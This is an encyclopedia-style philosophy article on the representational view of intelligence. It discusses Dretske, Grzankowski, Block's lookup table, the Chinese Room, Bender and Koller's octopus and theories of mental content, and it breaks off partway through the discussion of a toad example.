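# The Representational View of Intelligence

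## What the view claims

The representational view of intelligence is a position in the philosophy of mind. It holds that an intelligent system must have internal states that mean something, and that what those states mean must help to explain what the system does. Clever behaviour alone is not enough. The American philosopher Fred Dretske set out the idea in *Can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), as part of a wider attempt to explain thought and meaning in terms that fit the natural sciences. Alex Grzankowski applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability* (2024). He was answering a group at Microsoft who had set the model GPT-4 a long series of tasks in 2023 and reported "sparks" of general intelligence. Johan Largo, a philosopher at the University of Luxembourg,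 argues against both requirements in *Rethinking intelligence*, a conference abstract that also gives the clearest short statement of the argument he opposes.

### The two conditions

In a passage that Grzankowski quotes, Dretske wrote that a creature is not intelligent merely because it both thinks and acts. "The thinking must – sometimes at least – explain the doing". The qualification "sometimes at least" allows for movements that thought does not explain. A patient is still intelligent even though her leg jumps when the doctor taps her knee.

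Grzankowski starts with single symbols instead of whole beliefs and plans. He requires that a system handle its signals or symbols "(at least in part) in virtue of their meanings". This means that the system must have meaningful internal states, and that the meaning of those states must help to produce its behaviour.

A map can illustrate the terms. A walker leaves a station and wants to reach the hospital. Her paper map has a blue line with a black bar across it, which she reads as a river and a bridge. She turns left, finds the bridge and crosses.

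The map is a representation because it stands for something and can do so correctly or incorrectly. If a flood has carried the bridge away, the map is wrong, whereas a coffee stain on the same sheet isn't right or wrong about anything. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical thing that carries the meaning, here paper and ink. The content is what the map shows, that there is a bridge to the left of the station. Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, defines content as the conditions that settle whether a representation is true or false or, where it sets a goal, whether the goal has been met. The same content can have different vehicles, such as paper or a phone screen. The same vehicle could also have had different content, for example if printers had used blue lines for railways. In a brain, the vehicle might be a pattern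 of firing nerve cells. In a language model, it might be a vector of activations, a list of numbers that the network computes while it processes a text.

The second condition concerns cases where changing a representation's content would change what happens. At the station, a map of another city would have sent the walker the wrong way. If she later folds her map under a wobbling café table, it steadies the table because of its thickness, so a map of another city would work just as well.

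Largo's abstract words the condition in two ways that are easy to confuse. In the first, the system must use its representations to cause behaviour. In the second, the contents of those representations must causally explain behaviour. Almost any computer meets the first, looser condition, since its internal states cause its outputs. Dretske and Grzankowski mean the stricter one. Dretske's causal account tries to explain how content could affect behaviour when physical things such as light, ink and nerve cells seem to do all the causing. Largo denies that contents have any causal role.

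### Original and derived meaning

The map is an imperfect example because it lies outside the walker and gets its meaning from a cartographer and a set of conventions. Philosophers call this derived meaning. But the walker's memory of the route a week later seems to mean something to her without anyone having assigned it a meaning. This is called original meaning, though some authors call it intrinsic or non-derived.

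Grzankowski illustrates the distinction with an eight-bit entry in a computer, with four bits for an operation and four for a location. An engineer can correctly describe the entry as an instruction to load a certain address, and the description helps to explain what the machine does next. But the same bits could have meant something completely different if the engineers had designed the machine differently. Because the entry has its meaning only through the design, Grzankowski concludes that the machine is doing nothing intelligent. He contrasts it with a creature that learns to reach for fruit. Some state in its brain reliably correlates with fruit overhead, and reaching at those moments brings food. Over time, the state comes to control the reaching because of this correlation, without a designer giving the state its meaning.

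As Grzankowski uses it, the first condition therefore requires original meaning. He thinks machines might have it as well as animals, since machine learning shapes a network's internal states in a way that no engineer specifies line by line. In *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), McNamara had already doubted Dretske's assumption that a state can govern behaviour through its content only if the system acquired the state by dealing with its surroundings. McNamara distinguished acquiring a state that represents from having a state that comes to represent. An engineer could install a state in advance, and it could become a representation once the machine was at work in the world. This proposal keeps both conditions but makes them easier for a machine to meet.

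A more radical doubt is whether anything has original meaning. The philosopher Daniel Dennett mocks the doctrine that people are "Unmeant Meaners", by analogy with Aristotle's God, the Unmoved Mover, and says that he has never believed in it. If he is right, and intelligence requires wholly underived meaning, then nobody is intelligent. A defender of the view would then have to treat the difference between a person's memory and a computer's register as one of degree, or find some other way to distinguish them.

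### How strong the claim is

The representational view says that its two conditions are necessary for intelligence, meaning that nothing can be intelligent without meeting both. A necessary condition may not be sufficient, or enough to bring about the result. For example, a petrol engine needs fuel to run, but a full tank is not enough if the battery is flat.

Grzankowski says that he cannot give necessary and sufficient conditions for intelligence or for cognition. But he finds it "exceedingly plausible" that cognition at least requires the right kind of symbol manipulation, the kind in which meaning plays a part. This lets him rule systems out. Ruling them in is harder, and here he seems to merge two claims. He writes that a small network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello has what it takes for a real spark of intelligence if it meets Dretske's standard, though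 perhaps not for being an intelligent player. Meeting a necessary condition is not enough to show this. Grzankowski must also take the two conditions to be a part or a beginning of intelligence, which is a further claim and needs its own defence. Nancy Salay, in *An Unconventional Look at AI*, goes at least as far when she calls the capacity to represent "arguably the mark of intelligence", since a mark is normally something that lets us identify a thing.

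The boldest claim of this family is the older physical symbol system hypothesis, proposed in 1976 by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research. A physical symbol system holds symbols as physical patterns, combines them into larger expressions, and has processes that create, copy, change and destroy those expressions. Newell and Simon proposed that being such a system is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action. Anything capable of such action would turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and any physical symbol system that was large enough could be organised to act with general intelligence. They meant this as an empirical hypothesis that findings in psychology and engineering could refute.

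Unlike Newell and Simon's hypothesis, the representational view does not claim that representations are sufficient for intelligence. It also allows them to take more forms. Coelho Mollo points out that neural networks can have representations that combine only loosely, with fuzzy boundaries and soft constraints rather than rigid logical rules. The view is stricter about meaning. Newell and Simon's symbols refer to things in the sense that a system with the symbol can act on the thing or behave in ways that depend on it, but their hypothesis does not depend on whether the meaning belongs to the system or to its programmer.

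The claim can be stronger or weaker in a second way, and the objections to the view depend on it. The two conditions might be part of the concept of intelligence, as being unmarried is part of the concept of a bachelor. They might instead hold of every possible intelligent thing without being part of what the word means. The usual comparison is water, which many philosophers think must be H₂O, although people used the word for centuries before chemists discovered this. Or the conditions might hold only of the intelligent things we know of, much as all known cells keep their genes in DNA but life elsewhere might not.

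Largo surveys definitions of intelligence from psychology, neuroscience and AI, and says they do not need mental representations. His survey bears most directly on the claim about the concept. If competent researchers define intelligence without mentioning representations, the word's meaning probably does not require them. The survey has little bearing on the claim about every possible case, just as the history of the word "water" has little bearing on chemistry. One possible creature, real or imagined, would refute that claim if it were intelligent and failed a condition. Only an actual animal or machine of this kind could refute the claim about the intelligent things we know.

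That last claim is also the easiest to accept. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, treats the central role of representations in higher cognition as fairly uncontroversial. Coelho Mollo makes an even weaker claim, that certain demanding kinds of representational processing partly explain certain kinds of intelligence, mostly the very flexible and general kinds. But we can infer little about a new kind of machine from a claim about known cases. Even if every known intelligent animal relies on representations, a language model without them might still be intelligent.

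Grzankowski therefore needs more than this, and his argument suggests that he wants it. He relies on an imaginary machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation, which he accepts nobody will build but considers possible. Such a machine bears on what could count as intelligence, but it is no evidence about the intelligent things we know. He also offers the requirement as a controversial hypothesis, however, and leaves room for alien intelligence in materials quite unlike brains. All this best fits a reading on which he thinks the conditions hold of every possible intelligent thing, and regards this as plausible but unproved. Dretske's sentence about thinking and doing would fit either that reading or the one about the concept.

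### Which sense of intelligence

Pavese's *Intelligence Socialism* reports Dretske's distinction between two ways of thinking about intelligence. It can be like money, which most people have in some quantity, or like wealth, which only people with more than the average have. The two conditions make most sense as conditions for having any intelligence at all, in the first sense. They do not measure how intelligent a system is, so they cannot be used to rank a chess grandmaster above a crow.

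Pavese also lists Dretske's 1993 paper among works in which behaviour counts as intelligent whenever it is goal-directed, flexible and adaptive. This classification is hard to reconcile with Grzankowski's reading, because two systems could behave in those ways even if thought explained the behaviour of only one. The sentence Grzankowski quotes supports his reading, and so does McNamara's reply from the same year. McNamara takes Dretske to be concerned with states that govern behaviour because of their content.

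Grzankowski narrows the subject further to cognitive intelligence, the kind that shows in conversation and problem solving, as opposed to athletic or emotional intelligence. He reaches the two conditions by arguing that cognitive intelligence requires cognition, and that cognition requires handling symbols because of what they mean. Both claims are open to challenge. Coelho Mollo uses "cognition" as a broad term for certain internal processes, which may be at work in quite rigid and automatic behaviour, and "intelligence" for behaviour that is general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive. Those definitions leave open whether everything intelligent is also cognitive. Coelho Mollo also cites theorists who define cognition by the way living things maintain and organise themselves, without mentioning representations.

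Understanding requires more than intelligence, at least if it means grasping that one's words have meanings. Grzankowski rejects requiring such a grasp as circular, since a system would already have to be an intelligent language user to become one. He requires that meaning guide the processing, whether or not the system grasps that it does. He sometimes writes of intelligence and understanding together, but the two conditions concern intelligence.

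Neither condition concerns whether a system is conscious or what its experience is like. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that some language models already have internal states with intrinsic meaning, which would satisfy the first condition. In a blog post about the paper, they warn that having such states does not entail having a mind, understanding language or being conscious.

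### The argument against tests of behaviour

The view matters to the debate about language models because it is the basis of an argument that Largo reconstructs in *Rethinking intelligence*. The argument is that intelligence depends on having representations with meaning and using them to cause behaviour, and that "black-box" studies, which look only at a model's inputs and outputs, account for neither. The conclusion is that such studies give us no reason to think that language models are intelligent.

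The conclusion is only about what one kind of evidence can support, so a model could be intelligent even if the argument were entirely correct. Largo objects to the opening premise about what intelligence depends on, and describes himself as "slightly neutral" about the rest.

A test can be evidence that a condition is met without proving it. Grzankowski credits children and crows with intelligence partly based on their behavior, because evolutionary biology and neuroscience give independent grounds for thinking that their inner workings resemble those of an intelligent adult. For language models, the argument therefore also needs the premise that we have no comparable background knowledge connecting what they write with what goes on inside them.

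## Why behaviour alone is said not to be enough

The case for the representational view rests mostly on examples. A philosopher describes a system that gives all the right answers, then explains how it produces them, and expects readers to stop considering it intelligent. If learning how the system works changes their judgement, its inner workings presumably matter. Grzankowski uses four examples: a horse, a man in a box, an enormous table of conversations and an octopus. They support different conclusions, not all of them about meaning.

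### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s a German horse named Hans seemed able to do arithmetic. When someone asked him for seven times two, he tapped his hoof fourteen times. A commission of 13 experts, led by the psychologist Carl Stumpf, looked for trickery and found none, according to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*.

Another psychologist, Oskar Pfungst, then tested Hans under different conditions. Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020) quotes his description of one test. Hans's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, whispered a number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered a second number, and Hans had to add them. Neither man knew the other's number, so only Hans could have known the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 right. Horse Journals reports that Hans was right 89 percent of the time when von Osten knew the answer and Hans could see him, and 6 percent of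 the time when von Osten did not know it.

Pfungst also watched the questioners. According to FutureLearn, their breathing, posture and expression showed a slight tension while Hans tapped, and this tension disappeared at the correct tap. They had been signalling him to stop without realising it.

Grzankowski concludes that how a system completes a task matters. To do arithmetic, Hans would have had to work with numbers, but he was working with people's faces and bodies. Hans is an awkward example for the representational view, though, because he very likely had internal states that stood for the posture of the person in front of him, and those states controlled his tapping. He may well have met both conditions, even though he lacked states about numbers. The case therefore supports the second condition only in a limited way: the right contents have to explain an animal's performance before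 we credit it with a particular ability.

Pfungst exposed the cue with further tests of behaviour, as Grzankowski acknowledges. He never looked inside the horse. Someone who thinks intelligence is purely a matter of behaviour can accept the whole story. On their view, a horse that fails whenever nobody nearby knows the answer doesn't behave like a horse that can add.

### The Chinese Room

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of machine behaviour in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person in other rooms, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Language models now reliably pass short, controlled versions of the test, according to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026).

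One weakness of the test is that it relies on judges, who can mistake a simple program for an intelligent one. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a program of about two hundred lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. It looked for key words and turned them into questions. If a user typed that her father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when she thought of her father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Judges can also make the opposite mistake and reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical.

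The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, from 1980, describes a system that would fool careful judges. In Grzankowski's version, a visitor to a carnival writes a Chinese sentence on a whiteboard and posts it into a box. The whiteboard comes back with a sensible reply in perfect Chinese. A man inside the box, who knows only English, finds the marks in a set of tables, follows a flowchart and copies out the marks it leads to. He doesn't know what either message means.

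The example seems to support both conditions. The marks mean something to the visitor and to whoever wrote the tables, but apparently nothing to the box, so the box lacks original meaning. Meaning also seems to play no part in the processing, because a man with the same tables would have copied out the same reply even if the marks had meant something else.

Many of Searle's critics answer that the whole system understands Chinese, including the man, the tables, the flowchart and the whiteboard. After all, no single nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese either. Searle replied that the man could memorise all the rules and do the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand a word. But the critics can still say that the memorised rules form a second system in the same head, with knowledge that the English speaker can't access.

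Block's discussion gives a reason to distrust first reactions here. He reports a point the philosopher William Lycan made while defending a different imaginary system, made up of many small workers. Someone shrunk to the size of a molecule and placed inside a person's sensory cortex would see molecules bouncing about, and might find it absurd that they had anything to do with anyone's experience. Block admits that this changes one's intuitions. The man in the box has a similarly close view of a very large process, so his failure to find understanding there is weak evidence that there is none.

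*Robot Intentionality III*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, contrasts Dretske with two of Searle's critics, Block and Margaret Boden, who argued that the room does contain meaning. Dretske accepted Searle's basic point that nobody will create intelligence along the lines of the room. He treated this as an engineering problem of finding simple parts that already have original meaning and building a mind from them.

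### Block's lookup table

The Chinese Room does not specify how the tables work. A flowchart that could handle any conversation might involve very sophisticated processing, which makes it easier to credit the system with understanding. Block's own example rules this out by making the processing as simple as possible.

Block first revises the Turing test so that the result doesn't depend on how gullible the judge is. In the revised version, conversational intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". He says "capacity" because a paralysed person, or a clever person pretending to be stupid, can have it without showing it.

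Block then describes a machine that has this capacity. People can type only a finite number of things in an hour, so a huge team of programmers could in principle list every hour-long conversation in which one side's remarks all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what his Aunt Bertha would say. When a user types a sentence, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After the user's next remark, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences and prints the fourth sentence from one of them. In a tidier version, the programmers arrange the conversations as a tree, with one stored reply to each thing the user might say.

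Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant play is no evidence that he is brilliant. Block's main objection, however, is that the machine's processing is elementary, rather than that its intelligence comes from someone else. He says the machine would be just as stupid if the same table had come into existence through a cosmic accident, because the processing would be the same.

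The obvious objection is that nobody could build it. Suppose the user has only ten sensible remarks to choose from at each turn, and the conversation runs for 100 turns. The tree has 10 branches after one turn, 100 after two, and 10¹⁰⁰ at the end. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if the programmers could store a whole branch on a single atom, they would need the atoms of 10²⁰ such universes. Ten remarks is also a very low estimate. Block cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense, which he admits is an arbitrary guess, a conversation of 100 sentences could go in (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, ways.

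Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking a definition of intelligence, and one coherent counterexample is enough to refute a definition, even if the counterexample is physically impossible. He adds, playfully, that if matter somewhere were infinitely divisible, the table might fit into something the size of a head.

Coelho Mollo grants that such machines may be conceivable, but doubts that intuitions about cases this outlandish deserve much weight. He also thinks they don't threaten his own behavioural account of intelligence, because he offers it as a practical guide for scientists, which can fail in contrived cases and still be useful for the animals and machines that actually exist. This seems right. Block's argument works against the claim that intelligence just is the capacity for sensible conversation, but it doesn't show that sensible conversation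 is poor evidence of intelligence.

No physical machine could hold the table, so any real machine that talks sensibly for an hour about whatever its users choose must be using a method that needs less storage than looking up whole conversations. Block warns that a mixture of small trees and simple tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored and lose track of the conversation. Sustained good behaviour still tells us a little about the processing behind it, though the inference isn't certain and doesn't tell us whether the processing involves meaning.

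### What Block's machine leaves open

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it, a thesis he calls psychologism. On his view, two systems could match exactly in everything they do and would do, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all.

Psychologism is weaker than the representational view. It says that at least one kind of processing cannot produce intelligent behaviour, but doesn't say what kind can. Block insists on this because he wants to allow that Martians could be intelligent even if their psychology worked quite differently from ours. He says that his machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires. He suggests that this richness may have to do with abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and wishes he could say more.

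On the representational view, the missing element is meaning. The sentences in the table mean something to the programmers, but the machine merely compares strings of letters, so it fails both conditions if the first requires original meaning. The machine also never learns. A user could explain the rules of a new card game and the machine would then discuss the game correctly, but only because the programmers had foreseen that lesson too. Nothing inside the machine would change except its place in the tree. It also has no general method for tackling new problems. Any of these deficiencies might be the reason it is unintelligent.

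The reason might instead be the machine's size. Newell and Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the work. Block credits Dennett with the suggestion that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without such an explosion. Block answers that this definition concedes psychologism, since it puts a condition on internal processing. He also sees a problem with the condition. Human brains may only postpone the explosion for long enough, in which case a strict version would count people as unintelligent, and a lenient version might count some variant of his machine as intelligent. But the amended definition gives little support to the representational view, because it requires a certain kind of internal processing without mentioning meaning.

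Another of Block's examples fits the representational view better. He imagines a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It needs no list of conversations, and it could carry on for a decade with the same equipment. Block thinks it arguably isn't intelligent, because it is computing the paths of particles in order to mimic someone doing philosophy. His objection is largely about what the machine's states represent. But this conclusion is much less secure, since many people would say that a perfect simulation of a thinker thinks, and Block concedes that his argument here is incomplete.

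### The octopus

To show that meaning is what is missing, a defender of the representational view needs a system that is flexible, learns from experience and has no giant table, but still seems to lack intelligence because it lacks meaning. Grzankowski finds one in a thought experiment from *Climbing towards NLU*, by the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020).

Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages along an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is very good at statistics, and in time he can predict how B will reply to A. One day he cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

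Small talk goes well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but he noticed that B used to praise similar messages, so he praises the catapult. A accepts the reply because she assumes the sender meant something by it. Finally a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks. She begs for advice on making a weapon, but the octopus has nothing useful to say.

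Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, written as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*). The expression *e* might be the words "open the window", and the intent *i* is what a speaker wants to get across with them, which concerns something outside language. Understanding is getting from *e* to *i*. The octopus has only encountered expressions. Bender and Koller argue that no amount of such data could teach him the intents, and that the same holds for a language model that learns only by predicting text.

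Grzankowski thinks the octopus falls short because the meaning of the signals plays no part in how he handles them. Unlike Block's machine, the octopus learns and copes with new messages, so his problem can't be a lack of flexibility.

This narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The octopus in the story is stipulated to be intelligent but doesn't understand English, so the story shows at most that understanding English requires states with the right contents. Like Hans, the octopus even seems to meet both conditions for something else, because in Grzankowski's own retelling it accurately represents the statistical relationships between the signals and uses that representation to choose its replies.

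The octopus in the original story is also an imperfect imitator. Bender and Koller argue that a system that learns only from form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, and they use the bear to show how. When they typed a similar plea into GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" If they are right, the octopus's behaviour would eventually reveal his lack of understanding. But if he could learn to give good advice about bears, it would be much less obvious that he knows nothing about them. Later chatbots do give sensible answers to such requests, which makes the bear a poor example of something that language models can't do. This doesn't directly refute Bender and Koller, since developers also train these systems on people's ratings of their replies and often on images.

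A rival account is that the octopus lacks a practical ability. Bender and Koller note that he couldn't pick out a coconut from a set of objects. Someone who defines intelligence by behaviour can require this ability too, by asking for a wider range of tests than a telegraph cable allows.

Other philosophers doubt that the octopus's messages lack meaning. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) points out that people can talk about Aristotle although their only links to him are texts and testimony. Unlike the octopus, however, people can also perceive many of the things they talk about. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) similarly suggests that a long causal chain leads from cats, through what people write about them, to a language model's activations. Others appeal to the links between concepts. Millière and Buckner describe the view that "perpetual motion machine" gets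 its meaning from how it relates to other concepts, since no such machine exists for it to refer to. A learner might pick up these relations from text alone.

These replies help more with the first condition than with the second. Even if the octopus's word "coconut" refers to coconuts, he might choose it purely because of its position in a pattern. But suppose one of his internal states reliably goes with A being hungry, and he comes to rely on it because it helps him predict her messages. He would then seem very similar to Grzankowski's creature, whose internal state comes to control reaching because it goes with overhead fruit. By that standard, the octopus might have a state that means hunger, and he might use it because of what it means.

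Grzankowski allows that predicting the next word might be a way of understanding language, and says his complaint is about an octopus who *only* predicts. But the example was supposed to show whether the octopus only predicts. Without a theory of what gives a state its meaning, the intuition that the octopus is just matching patterns can't establish that his states lack meaning.

### Kicking the doctor

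Grzankowski's second argument, which he takes from Dretske, uses an everyday example instead of a strange machine. A doctor taps a patient's knee and her leg swings up. A moment later she kicks him on purpose, because he gave her a painful injection and she wants revenge. The two movements may look the same, but the second is an action because she does it for a reason, which consists of what she wants and believes. If she had believed that the nurse was to blame, she would have kicked the nurse.

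Grzankowski compares the imitators in his examples to the reflex because they produce the right movement without any thought about the subject governing it. This argument supports the second condition more directly than any of the examples does, because changing what the patient believes changes whom she kicks. It also supports the first, since a belief with no content couldn't be about the nurse or anyone else.

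It is less clear that only content can distinguish the deliberate kick from the reflex. The patient would hold back her deliberate kick if the doctor apologised or a child stepped in the way, whereas an apology would have no effect on the reflex. An observer could find this difference in flexibility by watching what she does. A defender of the representational view will say that her beliefs explain her flexibility, which is very plausible for human beings. But the argument begins with people, who have beliefs and desires if anything does, and it needs a further premise to apply to every possible intelligent thing.

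The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle rejected this view. He wrote in 1949 that when we judge that someone acts intelligently, we are asking about their capacities, skills and habits, not looking for hidden causes. He also thought the view led to a regress. People can think well or badly, so if every intelligent act needed an earlier act of intelligent thinking, that thinking would need another before it. The representational view can avoid this regress, however. It requires a state with content to help produce the behaviour, and this can happen without a prior act of thinking, as when a driver brakes for a red light in the middle of a conversation.

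### The "Sparks" study

Grzankowski used these arguments against the 2023 Microsoft study of GPT-4 by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues. The researchers gave the model tasks in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology, and judged it by its answers. Many tasks required unusual combinations of skills, which made it less likely that GPT-4 had memorised the solutions. The team described its approach as "somewhat subjective and informal", but concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early and incomplete version of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities.

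Grzankowski's first objection is based on the point about background knowledge. The team's tests drew on research on people and animals. In a false-belief test, for example, a child has to work out where someone with outdated information will look for cookies. A correct answer is good evidence of thought in a child, but it may not be good evidence of thought in GPT-4, which runs on silicon and learned from a vast amount of internet text. Grzankowski concludes that researchers would need tests suited to an alien intelligence.

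The other objection is that the study didn't rule out imitation. People marvelled at Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, but Grzankowski observes that we don't regard it as intelligent. GPT-4 might also perform excellently without being intelligent, either because it follows something like a script or because meaning plays no part in what it does.

Higher scores alone don't answer either objection, even though language models have improved enormously since 2023, because Block's machine would also score extremely well. Evidence that language models are not lookup tables is more informative. Millière and Buckner note that the models memorise some of their training text word for word, but that their capacity to memorise is limited and they produce text that their training data does not contain. This largely deals with the worry that their answers are scripted.

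The kind of testing that Pfungst used can also expose cruder forms of imitation. Bender and Koller describe work on BERT, an earlier language model that did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. When researchers added altered examples that made telltale words useless as clues, its score fell to the level of guessing. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner points out that a simple chatbot may reply angrily to an insult, but no trace of the anger remains once the insult is deleted from the conversation. Buckner thinks such a system mimics the verbal signs of an emotion it doesn't have, and anyone can check this from the outside.

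Grzankowski's worry about meaning is harder to test this way. If a system could pass every such control while its internal states meant nothing, passing would not show that it met the two conditions. He therefore wants researchers to look inside the networks. But to recognise a meaningful state there, they first need to know what would make a pattern of activations mean anything.

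## The first condition: what gives an internal state meaning

A theory of content tries to explain how a physical state, such as a pattern of firing nerve cells, can mean something. Most philosophers who offer such theories use only facts that the natural sciences recognise, such as causes, probabilities and evolutionary history. If they assumed an inner reader who understood the state, they would have to explain how the reader understood it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) distinguishes explaining why a state is a representation at all from explaining why it has one content rather than another.

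A defender of the representational view needs to explain both why a state means something and why it means what it does. Taken literally, the first condition concerns only whether a state means something. But a state with no particular content couldn't be correct or incorrect, and nobody could check whether its content helps to produce behaviour without knowing roughly what that content is.

### Information

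Dretske's earliest answer relied on information. A forester can read a tree's age off its rings because age and rings go together in a regular way, and on Dretske's account the rings would carry that information even if nobody ever looked at them. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarises the theory from a book published in 1981. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if

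P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1.

Here *k* is whatever the receiver already knows. A car's fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given the reading, it is certain that there is. The inequality on the right excludes things the driver already knew. Because knowledge is itself a meaningful state, Dretske later left *k* out when he used the idea to explain the simplest representations.

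The connection must also be lawful. If two telephones always happened to ring together by pure coincidence, neither would carry information about the other.

Dretske had three reasons for insisting on a probability of exactly 1. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal might make it 0.91 probable that a parcel is heavy and 0.91 probable that it is square. If weight and shape are independent, the probability that it is both is about 0.83, so the signal would carry each piece of information but not the two together. Second, two links in a chain of messages that are each 0.91 reliable may be only 0.83 reliable together, so the chain could fail to carry the information even though each link met the threshold. Third, it is unclear where to set a lower threshold. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red, and Dretske saw no reason to credit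 her with the information that it is.

So information can't be false. If the gauge sticks at half full while the tank is empty, its reading doesn't make it certain that there is petrol, so it doesn't carry that information. Dretske compares false information to a decoy duck, which isn't a kind of duck. That may be a sensible way to use the word "information", but a representation has to be capable of being wrong.

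A signal also carries too much information to give a belief its specific content. A signal that something is a square carries the information that it is a rectangle and that it isn't a circle. The sound of a doorbell carries the information that the bell is ringing and that someone is pressing the button. A belief could have one of these contents without the others.

A looser rule, that a state means whatever causes it, also fails, for a reason the philosopher Jerry Fodor explained in 1987. Suppose Joan has a brain state that cats usually cause, and one evening a small fox causes it. We want to say that she has mistaken a fox for a cat. But if the state means whatever causes it, it means "a cat or a small fox", and she is right. Under this rule, every apparent mistake adds another cause to the state's meaning and so stops being a mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the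 logician's word for an "or" statement. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) raises it against researchers who infer what a neural network represents from correlations alone.

### What a state is for

Dretske's 1981 theory already contained a way to explain false beliefs. Learning gives a structure in the brain the role of carrying a certain piece of information, and when a later instance of that structure fails to carry that information, the result is a false belief. Teleosemantics, a family of theories that dates from the 1980s, builds on the idea that a thing can have a job and fail to do it. It explains content in terms of biological functions.

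A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Most of these theorists hold that its function is to pump, because pumping helped ancestral animals survive and breed, which is why animals still have hearts. The thumping didn't help them do so. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did. Similarly, a state can have the function of indicating something even when it fails to indicate it. Dretske and David Papineau, another philosopher in this tradition, hold that learning can give a state its function, as evolution can.

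But functions can be ambiguous, as Dretske noticed in 1986. Some ocean bacteria that live without oxygen contain tiny magnets, which guide them down into mud that has little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. If the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions, the bacteria have misrepresented their surroundings, but if it is to indicate the local magnetic field, there has been no error, since the magnets indicate the field correctly. Evolution favoured the magnets because they indicated oxygen-free conditions by indicating the magnetic field.

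Dretske responded by requiring that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. A state that keeps acquiring new triggers doesn't seem to stand for any fixed list of them. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, so every creature's list of triggers is finite. The requirement would also deny content to perceptual systems that work from birth, and Dretske seems to have dropped it as a general condition in 1988.

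### Fly, food or moving speck

The best-known test case is an animal that catches prey by snapping at small, dark, moving things. Philosophers usually use a frog, but *Seeing Past Causes* (Collier, 2018) uses a toad and describes the circuit involved. Signals from the retina reach two groups of cells in the toad's brain. One group excites a third group, the T5.2 cells, while the other inhibits them. As a result, the T5.2 cells fire when something roughly worm-shaped comes into view, and their firing triggers the toad's attempt to catch it. They also fire at a red earthworm, *Eisenia foetida*, which tastes unpleasant and isn't toad prey.

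Now suppose that the toad snaps at a rolling pellet. Whether it has made a mistake depends on what the firing means.

On Dretske's 1981 definition, the firing can't carry the information that food is present, because pellets also set it off. At most, it carries the information that a small dark thing is moving there. If an experimenter can also make the cells fire with an electrode, the firing doesn't carry even that information in that laboratory, and in either case the toad can't be wrong.

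Ruth Millikan's theory gives a different answer because it starts with the system that uses the state, which she calls the consumer. In the toad, the consumer is the mechanisms that aim and shoot out the tongue. Their job is to feed the toad. They succeeded in ancestral toads when the firing coincided with food, and toads still have them because of those successes. The firing therefore means that there is food at that place, and a toad that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented the pellet as food.

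Critics complain that this makes the content absurdly detailed. An ancestral toad wouldn't have benefited from an infected fly, or from a healthy fly with a hungry crow beside it, so perhaps the firing means "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the visual system never received any signal that could distinguish such cases, so it can't have the function of marking them. This seems reasonable, but it makes the content depend partly on what the toad can detect, and a toad can't detect nourishment either.

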